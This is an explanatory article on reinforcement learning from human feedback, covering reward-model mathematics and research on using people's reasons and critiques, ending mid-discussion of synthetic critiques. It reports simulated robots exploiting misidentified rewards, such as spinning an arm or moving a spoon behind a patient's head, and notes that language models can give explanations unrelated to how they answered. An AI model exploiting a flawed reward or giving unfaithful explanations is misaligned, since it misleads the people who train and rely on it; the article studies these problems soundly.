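# Using human explanations, critiques and corrections in reinforcement learning from human feedback

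## How people train reward models, and the kinds of feedback they can give

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to do things that people can recognise as good but cannot define in a formula. Researchers first used it on game-playing programs and simulated robots, and developers now use it mainly on language models, the systems behind chatbots. People compare the system's outputs and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and the system then trains on the predictions, which cost far less than paying people to judge the outputs.

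People usually give feedback only by choosing the better of two outputs. Someone who has just read two answers from a chatbot generally knows more than which one they prefer. They may know why they prefer it, what is wrong with both answers, how to fix the better one, or that the chatbot's explanation of its own answer makes no sense. Researchers have tried to use all of this in training. How much it can help depends on how the standard procedure uses human feedback to change the model.

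### The standard procedure

RLHF involves two models. The policy is the model that developers are training to act or answer. The reward model learns from human feedback to score outputs, and developers then use its scores to train the policy.

The procedure took its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, watched pairs of video clips a second or two long, and picked the clip they preferred. Each choice took three to five seconds, and the experiments needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. The researchers asked for choices instead of numerical scores because people found choices easier to give in some domains, and the choices were just as useful for learning.

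Five years later Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. On a language model the steps are these:

1. Start from a model that can already follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts for which contractors had written good answers.
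2. Sample two or more outputs for the same prompt and ask a person which is better. The InstructGPT team did this for 33,000 prompts. Contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each, so one prompt gave between 6 and 36 pairs.
3. Fit the reward model to those choices. It is usually a language model whose last layer now puts out a single number.
4. Train the policy. It answers fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable.

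In the fourth step, no person reviews the answers, so the policy can learn what people know about good answers only through the reward model's scores. This was enough to make a large difference for InstructGPT. The contractors preferred its outputs to those of the same-sized original GPT-3 85 per cent of the time.

Step 3 needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired contests. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

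P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2. The difference is 1.0, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73.

Training compares this prediction with what the person chose. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice:

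loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the person picks A, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If they pick B, it is −log 0.27, about 1.31. Training widens the gap between the scores if they pick A and narrows it if they pick B. The push is nearly three times as strong for B (0.73 against 0.27) because the model had given A the higher probability.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the result, so 11.2 and 10.2 also give 0.73. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. A high reward score shows only that a response is preferred to others, which may be poor, just as a high Elo rating shows only that a player beats the others in a pool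 that may be weak.

People also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time. This assumption lowers the 0.73 above to 0.71 and caps the model's confidence in any predicted choice at 95 per cent. When a contractor called two clips equally good, the researchers counted half a vote for each, and they discarded pairs that the contractor could not compare.

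In step 4 the policy does not simply chase the highest score. Developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and π(y | x) and π₀(y | x) are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give that answer. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of two training algorithms, used β = 0.05 for most of its runs. With that value, an answer that the policy gives a thousand times as often as the starting model did has its reward reduced by 0.05 × log 1000, or about 0.35.

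According to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), one purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The reward model's scores mean little on text that is very different. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) report in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that language models trained without the penalty often start producing nonsense. Better reward models seem to need a smaller penalty. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* lowered β to 0.0325 for its larger reward models.

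Three variants come up often. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on human choices. A generative reward model learns from human feedback, like any reward model, but writes a critique before giving its verdict. An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt to evaluate outputs in place of a person. Lambert uses the last two terms almost interchangeably, but the difference matters when assessing what human feedback achieves, because an LLM judge may not have been trained on that feedback.

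The three-step InstructGPT recipe is now old. Lambert describes the leading models of 2026 as the product of many rounds of training, some of which replace the reward model with automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. AI models now also supply some of the preference judgments, and the share that still comes from humans in the newest systems is not public.

### Five responses to one bad summary

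Suppose a hospital letter tells a patient to take a blood thinner twice a day and to stop taking aspirin. A chatbot writes two summaries of the letter for the patient, and both wrongly say to take the blood thinner once a day. Summary A mentions the instruction to stop aspirin. Summary B leaves it out but is shorter and friendlier. When a nurse asks where the dose came from, the chatbot answers that patients usually take blood thinners once a day. The nurse could respond in five ways.

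| Kind of feedback | Definition | What the nurse might say |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A person's statement of which of two outputs is better, with no reason given | "A is better than B." |
| Reason | A person's statement of why they preferred one output, given together with a comparison | "A is better, because it tells the patient to stop the aspirin." |
| Critique | A written assessment of what is right or wrong in an output | "A is clear about the aspirin, but the dose is wrong." |
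| Correction | A changed version of an output, or an instruction that says how to change it | "Change 'once a day' to 'twice a day'." |
| Explanation-level judgement | A person's verdict on the explanation a model gives, or on the features it relied on, as distinct from a verdict on its answer | "What patients usually take is no basis for a dose. It has to come from the letter." |

The comparison shows how the nurse resolves a trade-off, and in that respect it is the most informative of the five forms of feedback, though it looks like the least informative. Summary B is friendlier and summary A is safer, and the nurse weighed these qualities and chose A. A list of faults in both summaries would not show how much friendliness would make up for an omitted warning.

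The comparison doesn't correct the dose, though, because both summaries get it wrong and the error cancels out of the score difference. Training still raises the score of summary A, which includes a wrong dose. Lambert notes more generally that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative, and that sometimes every answer in the set is incorrect.

The comparison also doesn't show which difference between the summaries led the nurse to choose A. Summary A is longer than B, so a reward model could fit the choice equally well by learning that longer summaries are better. The nurse's reason rules out that explanation by tying the preference to the aspirin warning. This helps in judging the next pair of summaries, where the longer one may lack the warning.

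The nurse needs a critique to point out the problem with the dose. A critique judges one output against whatever standard the nurse has in mind, so the nurse can fault both summaries. But it doesn't weigh an output's strengths against its flaws. "Clear about the aspirin, but the dose is wrong" doesn't show whether summary A is still usable, whether a summary with the right dose and no warning would be better, or what the right dose is.

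A correction supplies the right wording. It also yields a comparison without further work from the nurse, since the corrected summary is better than the original. Casper and colleagues describe training a reward model on such comparisons. The pair is unusually informative because the two summaries differ in a single phrase, so the preference can hardly be about anything else. But a correction takes more effort and skill. A nurse who knows the drug may notice at once that "once a day" looks odd, and still have to find the letter to correct it.

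The first four responses all concern the text of the summaries, whereas the explanation-level judgement concerns the chatbot's method and so applies to every letter it summarises. If training could use that judgement, the chatbot would take doses from the letter it is summarising, including doses that no nurse has checked. This depends on the chatbot's explanation being true. A language model can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it produced its answer, in which case the nurse hasn't judged the method it used.

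### Cases that test the definitions

By these definitions, "make it shorter" is a correction because it says how to change the output, while "it is too long" is a critique. The two are easy to confuse because each seems to imply the other, but neither reliably does. A patient may ask for a shorter summary only because they want to send it as a text message. If a developer recorded that request as "too long", the reward model would learn to penalize a fault that nobody had found. "It is too long" also doesn't specify what to cut, so a chatbot could respond to it by cutting the aspirin warning and make the summary worse. The same could happen with "make it shorter", so an instruction this vague provides much less information than a rewritten text.

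People can give a system instructions ("cut the second paragraph") or describe the result they want ("the patient should be able to read this in a minute"). In experiments cited in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), instructions worked better when the system had little autonomy, and descriptions worked better when it had a lot.

A nurse comparing two summaries might write, "A is better, but both get the dose wrong." This sentence contains a comparison and a critique. The dose error can't be why the nurse prefers A, because both summaries contain it. People often mix kinds of feedback like this, so anyone who collects free-text comments alongside comparisons will get critiques as well as reasons. Treating every comment as the reason for the preference would teach the reward model that the nurse chose A because of the dose.

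A reason need not be a full sentence. If the nurse picks summary A and highlights the line about aspirin, the highlight serves as a reason because it marks what the choice was about. Kaufmann and colleagues call this importance feedback, and they note that it cannot train a reward model alone because it must refer to some other judgement. Reasons have the same limitation, so the definition ties them to a comparison.

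"Right answer, wrong reason" is the case that the fifth kind of feedback exists for. Suppose the chatbot had given the dose as twice a day, correctly, and explained that patients always take blood thinners twice a day. A comparison, a critique of the summary or a correction would find nothing amiss. The fault would surface only with the next patient, on a different drug. Here the nurse approves of the answer and rejects the explanation, and the two verdicts have to be recorded separately or the second one disappears. (The word "reason" in this stock phrase refers to the chatbot's grounds. In the definitions above, a reason is always a person's, and it explains the person's own preference.)

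Lambert distinguishes outcome reward models, which are trained only on whether the final answer was correct, from process reward models, which are trained on labels that mark each step of the working as correct, neutral or incorrect. An outcome reward model would score the lucky dose as correct. A process reward model could catch it, but only if the bad generalisation appears as a written step. Step labels are similar to explanation-level judgements, but they record whether a step is correct, not whether it contributed to the answer.

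The fifth category covers explanations that a model gives of its own answers. It does not cover explanations that the user asked for. If a student asks a chatbot why blood thinners and aspirin do not mix, the explanation is the output, so an assessment of it is an ordinary critique.

Much of the research literature would call a thumbs-down a critique. Kaufmann and colleagues define critique as direct feedback on a single piece of behaviour, often in binary form, such as marking a robot's individual actions as good or bad. From here on, "critique" always means a written assessment, and "label" means a bare good-or-bad mark. The two convey very different information, so a claim that "critiques help" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind people gave.

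### Where the idea of richer feedback came from

The idea of teaching machines in words is older than the practice of asking people for comparisons. Liu (2023), in *Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, traces it to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that people might teach a machine as they teach a child, by pointing things out and naming them. In 1959 John McCarthy described an "advice taker", a program that would draw conclusions from statements its user typed in. In the 1980s Hayes-Roth and colleagues developed a general scheme for machines that receive advice, interpret it and incorporate it into their behavior.

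In the 2000s and around 2010, reinforcement learning researchers had people advise a program which action to take, reward it by hand, or criticise its actions one by one. In 2011, two groups independently proposed learning from people's preferences between behaviours. After the work of 2017, these comparisons replaced most other kinds of feedback, at least in the training of language models, because they suited the mathematics and were quick to collect.

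Many developers discard some of the information they collect even in comparisons. They ask people how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale from "slightly" to "much" better, but train only on which answer was preferred. Meta's Llama 2 was an exception. Its developers subtracted a margin from the score difference inside the loss, so that a strong preference required a wider gap between the two scores. Lambert reports that they dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefits diminished after scaling up. This is a small case, but it is a reason not to assume that more information per comparison must give a better model.

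Two surveys that first appeared in 2023 reviewed the alternatives. They are now dated, since the papers on generative reward models that Lambert lists are from 2024 onwards, but the surveys' classifications still influence the terms people use.

Kaufmann and colleagues' survey sorts feedback into eleven classes by six attributes. One attribute is how many outputs the person judges at a time, which is one for a critique and two or more for a comparison. Another is how far the person takes part, by watching, sharing control or acting alone. The rest are the size of the piece judged, whether the person judges raw behaviour or abstract features of it, whether they mean to give feedback, and whether they intend to evaluate, instruct or describe. The survey puts corrections under "improvements", where it separates fixes made afterwards from interventions made while the system is still acting. An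 intervention leaves no complete original to compare with the fix, because nobody knows what the system would have gone on to do.

That scheme puts all natural language in one class, which reflects its age and its origin in robotics. Words are one of several ways to give feedback to a robot arm, but nearly all feedback to a chatbot beyond a click comes in words, so a single class that combines reasons, critiques and instructions is too coarse to be much use. None of the eleven classes covers a person's judgment of the system's own explanation.

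Casper and colleagues argued that RLHF faces a trade-off between the richness and efficiency of feedback. They classed it as fundamental, meaning that no improvement within RLHF would fully remove it. Comparisons are quick but don't show precisely how strongly a person prefers one option to another. In their example, option A is always worth 1 to the evaluator. Option B is worth 10, but the evaluator recognises this only 40 per cent of the time and otherwise takes it to be worth nothing. A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to them would score A about 0.4 higher, although the evaluator values B at 4 on average and A at only 1. Numerical scores would show the strength of a preference, but people use scales inconsistently. Labels are easy to give but misleading when the available options leave out what the person wanted to say, and corrections take work and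 skill.

According to the survey, language can convey a lot of information in a single evaluation, but it is hard to capture in a reward model, especially because people speak imprecisely and use words differently across cultures. Researchers had methods for inferring rewards from language, but the survey reports that nobody had applied them to large language models as of 2023.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) gives six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and descriptions, a common mathematical form, using a framework that Jeon and colleagues proposed in 2020. The framework treats any feedback as a choice from a set of options, with a rule that maps each option to the behaviour it refers to. In a comparison, the options are two pieces of behaviour, and choosing one constrains the reward of that pair alone. A descriptive preference ranks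 one set of features above another, which constrains the reward of all behaviour that shows those features. The nurse's remark about the aspirin can be read, generously, as a descriptive preference, because it concerns any summary that includes the warning and any that leaves it out.

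## Reasons attached to comparisons

A reward model could mistake the length of summary A for the nurse's reason. Length here is a spurious feature, a property that accompanies preferred outputs in the training data but is not why people prefer them. The argument for collecting reasons is that comparisons often can't separate spurious features from the ones people care about, even when the reward model predicts the comparisons almost perfectly. Researchers have mostly studied this problem with simulated robots, because in a simulation they can write down the true reward and compare it with what the reward model learned.

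### Why comparisons leave the reward open

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box big enough to store toys. In every training comparison, the person prefers a large red box to a small blue one. The person cares about size, but a reward model that scores only colour would fit their choices just as well.

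A box has size 1 if it is large and 0 if it is small, and colour 1 if it is red and 0 if it is blue. Two candidate rewards are 2 × size and 2 × colour. On a training pair, each scores the preferred box at 2 and the other at 0, so both predict the person's choice with probability σ(2), or 0.88, and have a loss of 0.13. If the robot then faces a large blue box and a small red one, the size reward still gives a probability of 0.88 that the person prefers the large box, but the colour reward gives 0.12.

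A thousand more comparisons of the same kind would not help, because each one would add 0.13 to both losses. Any other weights on size and colour that add up to 2 also fit the training choices equally well. With a weight of 1 on each, for example, the two new boxes get the same score.

The general argument has four premises:

1. A comparison affects training only through the difference between two scores, and the person's answer carries at most one bit of information.
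2. In the comparisons that developers collect, spurious features often go along with the features that people care about.
3. A reward that depends on the spurious feature can then fit the comparisons as well as one that depends on the real feature, so the loss favours neither.
4. The policy will meet or produce outputs in which the two features come apart, and there the two rewards disagree about which output is better.

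The first premise follows from the Bradley-Terry formula, and the boxes show that the third can hold exactly. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses a more severe ambiguity, in which two rewards imply the same preferences over all possible behaviour, so no amount of preference data can separate them. The paper also shows that this ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same policy. Adding a constant to every score, for example, is harmless. With the boxes, by contrast, a comparison could separate the two rewards, but nobody made it. Whether that does harm depends on the fourth premise.

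*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), by Tien, He and colleagues, provides good evidence for the fourth premise. They trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each, generated from a known reward. In a task where an arm has to reach a target, the reward model predicted 96.6 per cent of held-out comparisons correctly. A policy trained on this model succeeded 10 per cent of the time, against 82.7 per cent for a policy trained on the true reward. Under the first policy, the robot folded its arm and spun. The reward model scored this behaviour 45 on average and the successful policy 3.4, so the reinforcement learning had worked and the learned reward was at fault.

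In another task, the robot had to feed a patient. Nearly all the training clips showed the spoon in front of the patient's face, so the reward model could fit them using the signed difference between the spoon's and mouth's positions instead of the distance between them. That difference keeps decreasing after the spoon passes the mouth, so the model rewarded the robot for moving the spoon behind the patient's head. Reinforcement learning makes failures like this more likely because it searches for high scores, and some of the highest lie outside the range of the training data.

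Better comparisons can also show which reward is right. If a person chose a large blue box over a small red one, the loss would be 0.13 for the size reward and 2.13 for the colour reward, so this one choice would identify size as the feature that matters. Tien and colleagues recommend wider coverage and methods that actively select what to ask. But to choose the decisive comparison deliberately, a developer must already suspect colour, and real outputs have many properties that might be spurious. When a person gives a reason, they name the feature that matters, which is evidence against all the others at once, including those nobody has thought of.

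Suppose the person adds "because it is larger", and that training scores the choice on size alone. The size reward gives the same prediction as before. The colour reward gives no weight to size, so it scores both boxes at 0 and gives the choice a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69.

| | 2 × size | 2 × colour |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the training choice | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Loss on the training choice | 0.13 | 0.13 |
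| Loss when only size counts | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Probability that the person prefers large blue to small red | 0.88 | 0.12 |

This calculation assumes that training can find the part of the reward that concerns size. Finding it is trivial with two labelled features, but it is the main difficulty when the input is a camera image and the reason is a sentence.

### Asking which features matter

One way round the problem is to use features that already have names. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, did this for the driving style of a simulated car, whose reward was a weighted sum of seven features such as speed and distance to other cars. After each comparison they asked which feature was most responsible for the person's preference. They modelled the answer like this:

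P(person names feature f) = exp(β · w_f · |Δ_f|) / Σᵢ exp(β · wᵢ · |Δᵢ|)

Here w_f is the feature's weight in the reward, Δ_f is the difference between the two options on that feature, and β measures how reliably people answer. In the box example with β = 1, the size reward gives a probability of 0.88 that the person names size, and the colour reward gives 0.12. If the two rewards started out equally probable, the answer "size" would make the size reward about seven times as probable as the colour reward, while the comparison alone would leave them equally probable.

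Ten students each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 that also asked for a reason. The researchers learned one reward from each set and had the students choose between the resulting driving styles in ten new situations. The students chose the style learned with reasons 74 per cent of the time. However, each comparison with a reason collected two answers, so some of the gain may come from having more feedback rather than from the reasons themselves. Letting people say "I don't know" also helped in simulation, which suggests that forcing people to give a reason can be worse than getting no reason.

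In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) used the features people don't mention when they explain a choice. If someone explains a choice between two mushrooms by their colour and shape, a listener would infer that weight didn't matter. They therefore swapped the values of the unmentioned features between the two mushrooms, kept the person's choice, and added the result to the training data as a new comparison. In the box example, "because it is larger" would turn the choice of large red over small blue into a choice of large blue over small red, which is the missing comparison. If mushrooms have six features and the reason names one, swapping the other five in every combination yields up to 31 new comparisons.

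Peng and colleagues combined this with a second loss, based on which mushroom people preferred on each separate feature. With simulated answers, the combination needed fewer comparisons than the standard procedure to learn an accurate reward. The advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered.

A study with 36 people gave similar results, but it was an easy test of reasons. The researchers gave participants a reward function and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score from it. Participants were passing on reasons they had just read, so the study did not test whether people know their own reasons. The study is also weak evidence about effort. Twelve participants who rated every feature found it harder to describe their preferences than the group that only made comparisons, but another twelve who rated every feature and also wrote a description reported no significant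 extra difficulty. Adding work is unlikely to make the task easier, so the groups were probably too small to measure the difference.

Neither method transfers easily to chatbots. Basu and colleagues needed features that people can interpret, and Peng and colleagues needed to match people's words to features, which they did with GPT-4 in a flight-booking task. Swapping features is even harder in text because, as they point out, it is not clear how anyone would exchange the toxicity of two answers without changing anything else.

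### Predicting the reason as a second task

A neural network can learn from reasons without swapping anything, if training makes it predict them. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to a robot that crosses rough ground in a simulator. People watched pairs of clips, picked one and ticked tags to explain the choice, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". The reward model has a shared layer that feeds two outputs, known as heads. One head gives the reward and the other gives a probability for each tag. The training loss is

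loss = comparison loss + 0.2 · reason loss + 0.001 · regularisation

where the reason loss compares the predicted tags with the ones the person ticked:

reason loss = −Σₖ [ cₖ log ĉₖ + (1 − cₖ) log(1 − ĉₖ) ]

In this formula, cₖ is 1 if the person ticked tag k and 0 if not, and ĉₖ is the predicted probability. The regularisation term, which uses no information from people, penalises large rewards and sudden changes in reward from one step to the next.

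People labelled 350 pairs, 315 of which were used for training. The policy trained on the simulator's own reward for reaching the goal safely, plus the learned human reward multiplied by 0.1 or 0.2. In the main result, adding the human reward raised the success rate from 67.5 to 77.5 per cent. This compares having a human reward with having none, so it can't show what the reasons contributed. The evidence on that comes from the ablation, in which the researchers trained reward models with and without each part of the loss. Three annotators also judged pairs of the resulting paths without knowing which policy had produced them.

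| Reward model's training loss | Success at weight 0.1 (%) | Success at weight 0.2 (%) | Blind rating at 0.1 (%) | Blind rating at 0.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 66.7 | 65.0 | 33.1 | 23.1 |
| Comparisons and reasons | 73.3 | 68.3 | 65.4 | 66.6 |
| Comparisons and regularisation | 75.0 | 81.7 | 68.3 | 81.8 |
| All three | 78.3 | 73.3 | 67.2 | 80.0 |

Adding reasons to comparisons improved results, with a large gain in the blind ratings. But regularisation alone did better than reasons alone in all four columns. With regularisation, adding reasons raised success by about 3 points at one weight, lowered it by about 8 at the other, and barely changed the blind ratings. The reason head may have acted mostly as another regulariser, steadying a reward model that had few examples to learn from. These results don't show that the robot learned what people meant by their tags.

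A reward model can also learn to predict reasons without basing its reward on them. In the box example, the model's shared layer might have one unit for size and one for colour. The reason head could use the size unit to predict "larger" perfectly while the reward head used only the colour unit. Both losses would be low, and the robot would still choose the small red box. The reason head wouldn't even need the size unit, because every preferred box in the training data has the same tag and the head could output that tag regardless of its input. Varied tags do force the shared layer to represent the relevant features, which makes it easier for the reward head to use them, but the reward head may still ignore them. To find out, a developer would have to test the reward on pairs where the features favour different options, or check whether it is sensitive to the moments that people mark as important.

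### Making the reward depend on the reason

Hwang and colleagues designed ReCouPLe to close this gap. A language model with fixed weights turns the task description and the reason into embeddings (lists of numbers), θ and ψ respectively. A second network is trained to turn each clip of behaviour into an embedding φ of the same length. The reward is the dot product φ·θ, which is large when φ and θ point in the same direction.

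ReCouPLe then splits φ into a part that lies along the reason and a part at right angles to it, the orthogonal part:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ
φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

Taking the dot product of each part with θ splits the reward in the same way, into r∥ and r⊥. The two add up to the full reward, so the trained model can score new behaviour without being given a reason.

Write Δ∥ for the difference in r∥ between the preferred and the rejected clip, and Δ⊥ for the difference in r⊥. The first loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the reason part alone:

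reason loss = −log σ(Δ∥)

This is the calculation that separated the two box rewards, but it is not enough. Consider the reward 2 × size + 3 × colour. Its size part explains the training choice well, with a loss of 0.13, and nothing in the reason loss discourages the weight on colour. On a large blue box against a small red one it scores 2 against 3, and gives only a 0.27 probability that the person prefers the large box. So a second loss has to stop the orthogonal part from explaining the choice as well. It comes in two versions:

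equality loss (ReCouPLe-EC) = (Δ⊥)²
inequality loss (ReCouPLe-IC) = −log σ(Δ∥ − Δ⊥) − log σ(Δ∥ + Δ⊥)

The equality loss for the example is 3², or 9, and is zero only when colour makes no difference to the pair. The inequality loss is milder. Its first term pushes the reason part to account for more of the choice than the orthogonal part does, and its second term is the ordinary comparison loss on the full reward.

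A third loss keeps the reason part from taking over the whole reward. It applies when the share of r∥ in the total exceeds a set fraction α:

ratio loss = max(0, |r∥| / (|r∥| + |r⊥| + ε) − α)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training minimises the reason loss plus weighted amounts of the ratio loss and of either the equality or the inequality loss.

These formulas still don't guarantee that the direction for "larger" represents size. Training determines where each clip's embedding lies, so if every large box were red, training could encode redness along that direction with the same losses. The experiments avoid this by attaching one reason to several tasks with opposite colour schemes. The larger cube is always red in a task where the robot picks up a cube, and always blue in a task where it places a cube in a bin. Encoding redness along the "larger" direction would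 therefore fit the first task but not the second.

### How well ReCouPLe worked

Hwang and colleagues generated 1,000 comparisons for each task by pairing clips in which a simulated arm handled the larger cube with clips in which it handled the smaller one. A program rather than a person labelled each pair, always choosing the larger cube and attaching the reason "the cube is larger". The researchers measured how often each reward model gave the higher score to the correct clip before and after they swapped the colours. Before the swap, this rate was at least 0.94 for every method on both tasks.

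| Method | Pick, colours swapped | Place, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, one task at a time | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Comparisons, both tasks together | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Added reason loss | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| ReCouPLe-EC, reasons on a quarter of pairs | 0.78 | 0.94 |

The fairest baseline for ReCouPLe-EC is the one that scored 0.60, not 0.54, because it also trained on both tasks, and the gain over it is still large. The "added reason loss", a variant of Peng and colleagues' method, trains a separate score to follow the reason without making the reward depend on it. It barely improved on comparisons alone, as expected if predicting the reason is not enough and the reward must depend on it. The ablation also suggests this. Without the equality loss, ReCouPLe's average accuracy after the swap fell from 0.872 to 0.726, close to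 the 0.71 that comparisons alone achieved across the two tasks. Every method's task description already contained the word "larger", so having the right word in the input wasn't enough either.

Giving reasons for a quarter of the pairs, or 250 per task, worked nearly as well as giving them for all 1,000. This matters in practice because people take longer to give reasons than comparisons. Varying the wording did no harm, and accuracy on Pick rose to 0.87 when 16 paraphrases replaced the single sentence.

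More data also improved ReCouPLe-EC, which reached 0.91 on Pick with 2,000 comparisons per task. Hwang and colleagues write that the other methods soon stop improving, but their figures only partly support this. When the data doubled, the method with an added reason loss rose from 0.62 to 0.76 on Pick, though it fell from 0.80 to 0.76 on Place. With more data, a reward model may sometimes learn to use the reason even when training doesn't require it.

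The spurious feature reduced accuracy more when the reward model worked from camera images. A model trained on comparisons from the Pick task alone scored 0.17 after the swap, so it had learned to follow colour and usually chose the wrong cube. ReCouPLe-EC scored 0.71 with two tasks and 0.96 with four.

ReCouPLe did not always score highest. In the four-task version without images, ReCouPLe-EC scored 0.86 on pulling the larger cube, while the added reason loss and comparisons alone both scored 0.91. In Meta-World, another set of simulated robot tasks, the researchers used varied reasons such as "lifts puck cleanly" and tested whether the reward carried over to a task absent from training. Both versions of ReCouPLe did better than the alternatives on that task, with ReCouPLe-EC scoring 0.66 and ReCouPLe-IC 0.63, against 0.55 for comparisons alone. But on one training task, pushing a puck past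 a wall, they scored 0.84 and 0.82, below the 0.89 for comparisons alone. Each Meta-World test had only 100 pairs, so a gap of 0.05 amounts to five pairs.

The main uncertainty is how much the results depend on the opposite colour schemes. Hwang and colleagues report no run of ReCouPLe on a single task, where "larger" and "red" would always go together. The multi-task baseline had the same opposite schemes and did poorly, so the reasons clearly helped. But the benefit may have come from indicating that two tasks share a feature, rather than from identifying that feature. If so, a developer whose data has the same bias throughout, such as a chatbot dataset in which better answers are nearly always longer, might gain much less.

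### When the stated reason is incomplete

People rarely list everything that influenced a choice. Suppose the robot picks up the large box gently in one clip and the small box roughly in the other. The person prefers the first clip "because the box is larger", but would also object to rough handling. If training treated the stated reason as complete, the model would learn that gentleness doesn't matter.

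Swapping unmentioned features makes this mistake. It would create a comparison in which the person prefers a large box handled roughly to a small box handled gently, and the person may not agree. Peng and colleagues limited this problem by swapping only the values that appear in the pair being compared, without assuming that the feature never matters, but the new comparison can still be false.

The orthogonal part of ReCouPLe's reward answers the objection better. It keeps gentleness in the reward even when the stated reason omits it, and the ratio loss allows for it. If the person explains another choice with "because it is gentler", gentleness becomes the reason part for that comparison, and training strengthens it. Incomplete reasons can therefore produce a fairly complete reward if each consideration comes up often enough. Comparisons without reasons also help, since they train the full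 reward in the ordinary way.

Within a single comparison, the two versions of ReCouPLe differ greatly in how strongly they penalise a consideration that the person left out. Suppose the person mentions only size, which accounts for a difference of 2 in the reward, while gentleness accounts for a further 1. The equality loss adds a penalty of 1 for the contribution of gentleness. The inequality loss adds only 0.11, because it is 0.36 with that contribution and would be 0.25 without it. Both losses push the contribution of gentleness towards zero, but evidence from other comparisons that gentleness matters can outweigh the inequality penalty much more easily.

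Neither version can distinguish a consideration that the person forgot to mention from a spurious feature. Gentleness and redness are both absent from the reason, so a loss that allows one to have an influence also allows the other. With cubes that differed only in size and colour, the more lenient version, ReCouPLe-IC, let colour have an influence again and scored 0.63 on Pick, while ReCouPLe-EC scored 0.82. The order reversed in a Meta-World test with varied reasons and a misleading background colour, where ReCouPLe-IC scored 0.79 and 0.90 on the two tasks and ReCouPLe-EC scored 0.71 and 0.76. A developer therefore has to judge how complete people's reasons are before choosing how strictly to enforce them.

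## Written critiques as training data for reward models

ReCouPLe represents each reason as a direction in an embedding space. One direction is enough for "the cube is larger", but a comment on a chatbot's answer may praise one paragraph, dispute a fact in the next and explain why the fact matters more. A chatbot's reward model is usually a language model, so it can process such a comment as text. Researchers have given the reward model a critique before it scores an answer, trained a model to reproduce written explanations, and had the reward model write its own critique, which they graded against a person's.

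### Critiques and rationales written by machines

A reward model that takes critiques as input needs one for every answer it scores. During policy training, it scores thousands of answers that no person has seen, so a machine has to write the critiques. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) prompted a language model to assess each answer separately, without showing it which answer the person had chosen. They appended each critique to its answer and trained an ordinary reward model on the combined text with the usual comparison loss.

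The results depended on which model wrote the critiques. The researchers trained reward models from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters (7B), using 5,000 human comparisons, and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. Accuracy on the reasoning questions rose from 55 to 75 per cent with critiques by GPT-4 Turbo, but fell to 43 per cent with critiques by a 7B chat model.

Ye and colleagues estimate that one comparison with a strong critique is worth about 40 without one, because reward models trained on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques outperformed those trained on 200,000 plain pairs. This ratio somewhat overstates the value of critiques. With only 5,000 plain pairs, the reward models were very poor, scoring below chance on easy chat questions. With critiques from a weaker model, Command R+, the advantage almost disappeared by 200,000 pairs. When the researchers started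 from a model already trained on many human preferences, GPT-4 Turbo's critiques lowered accuracy in most categories. They did not train a policy with any of these reward models.

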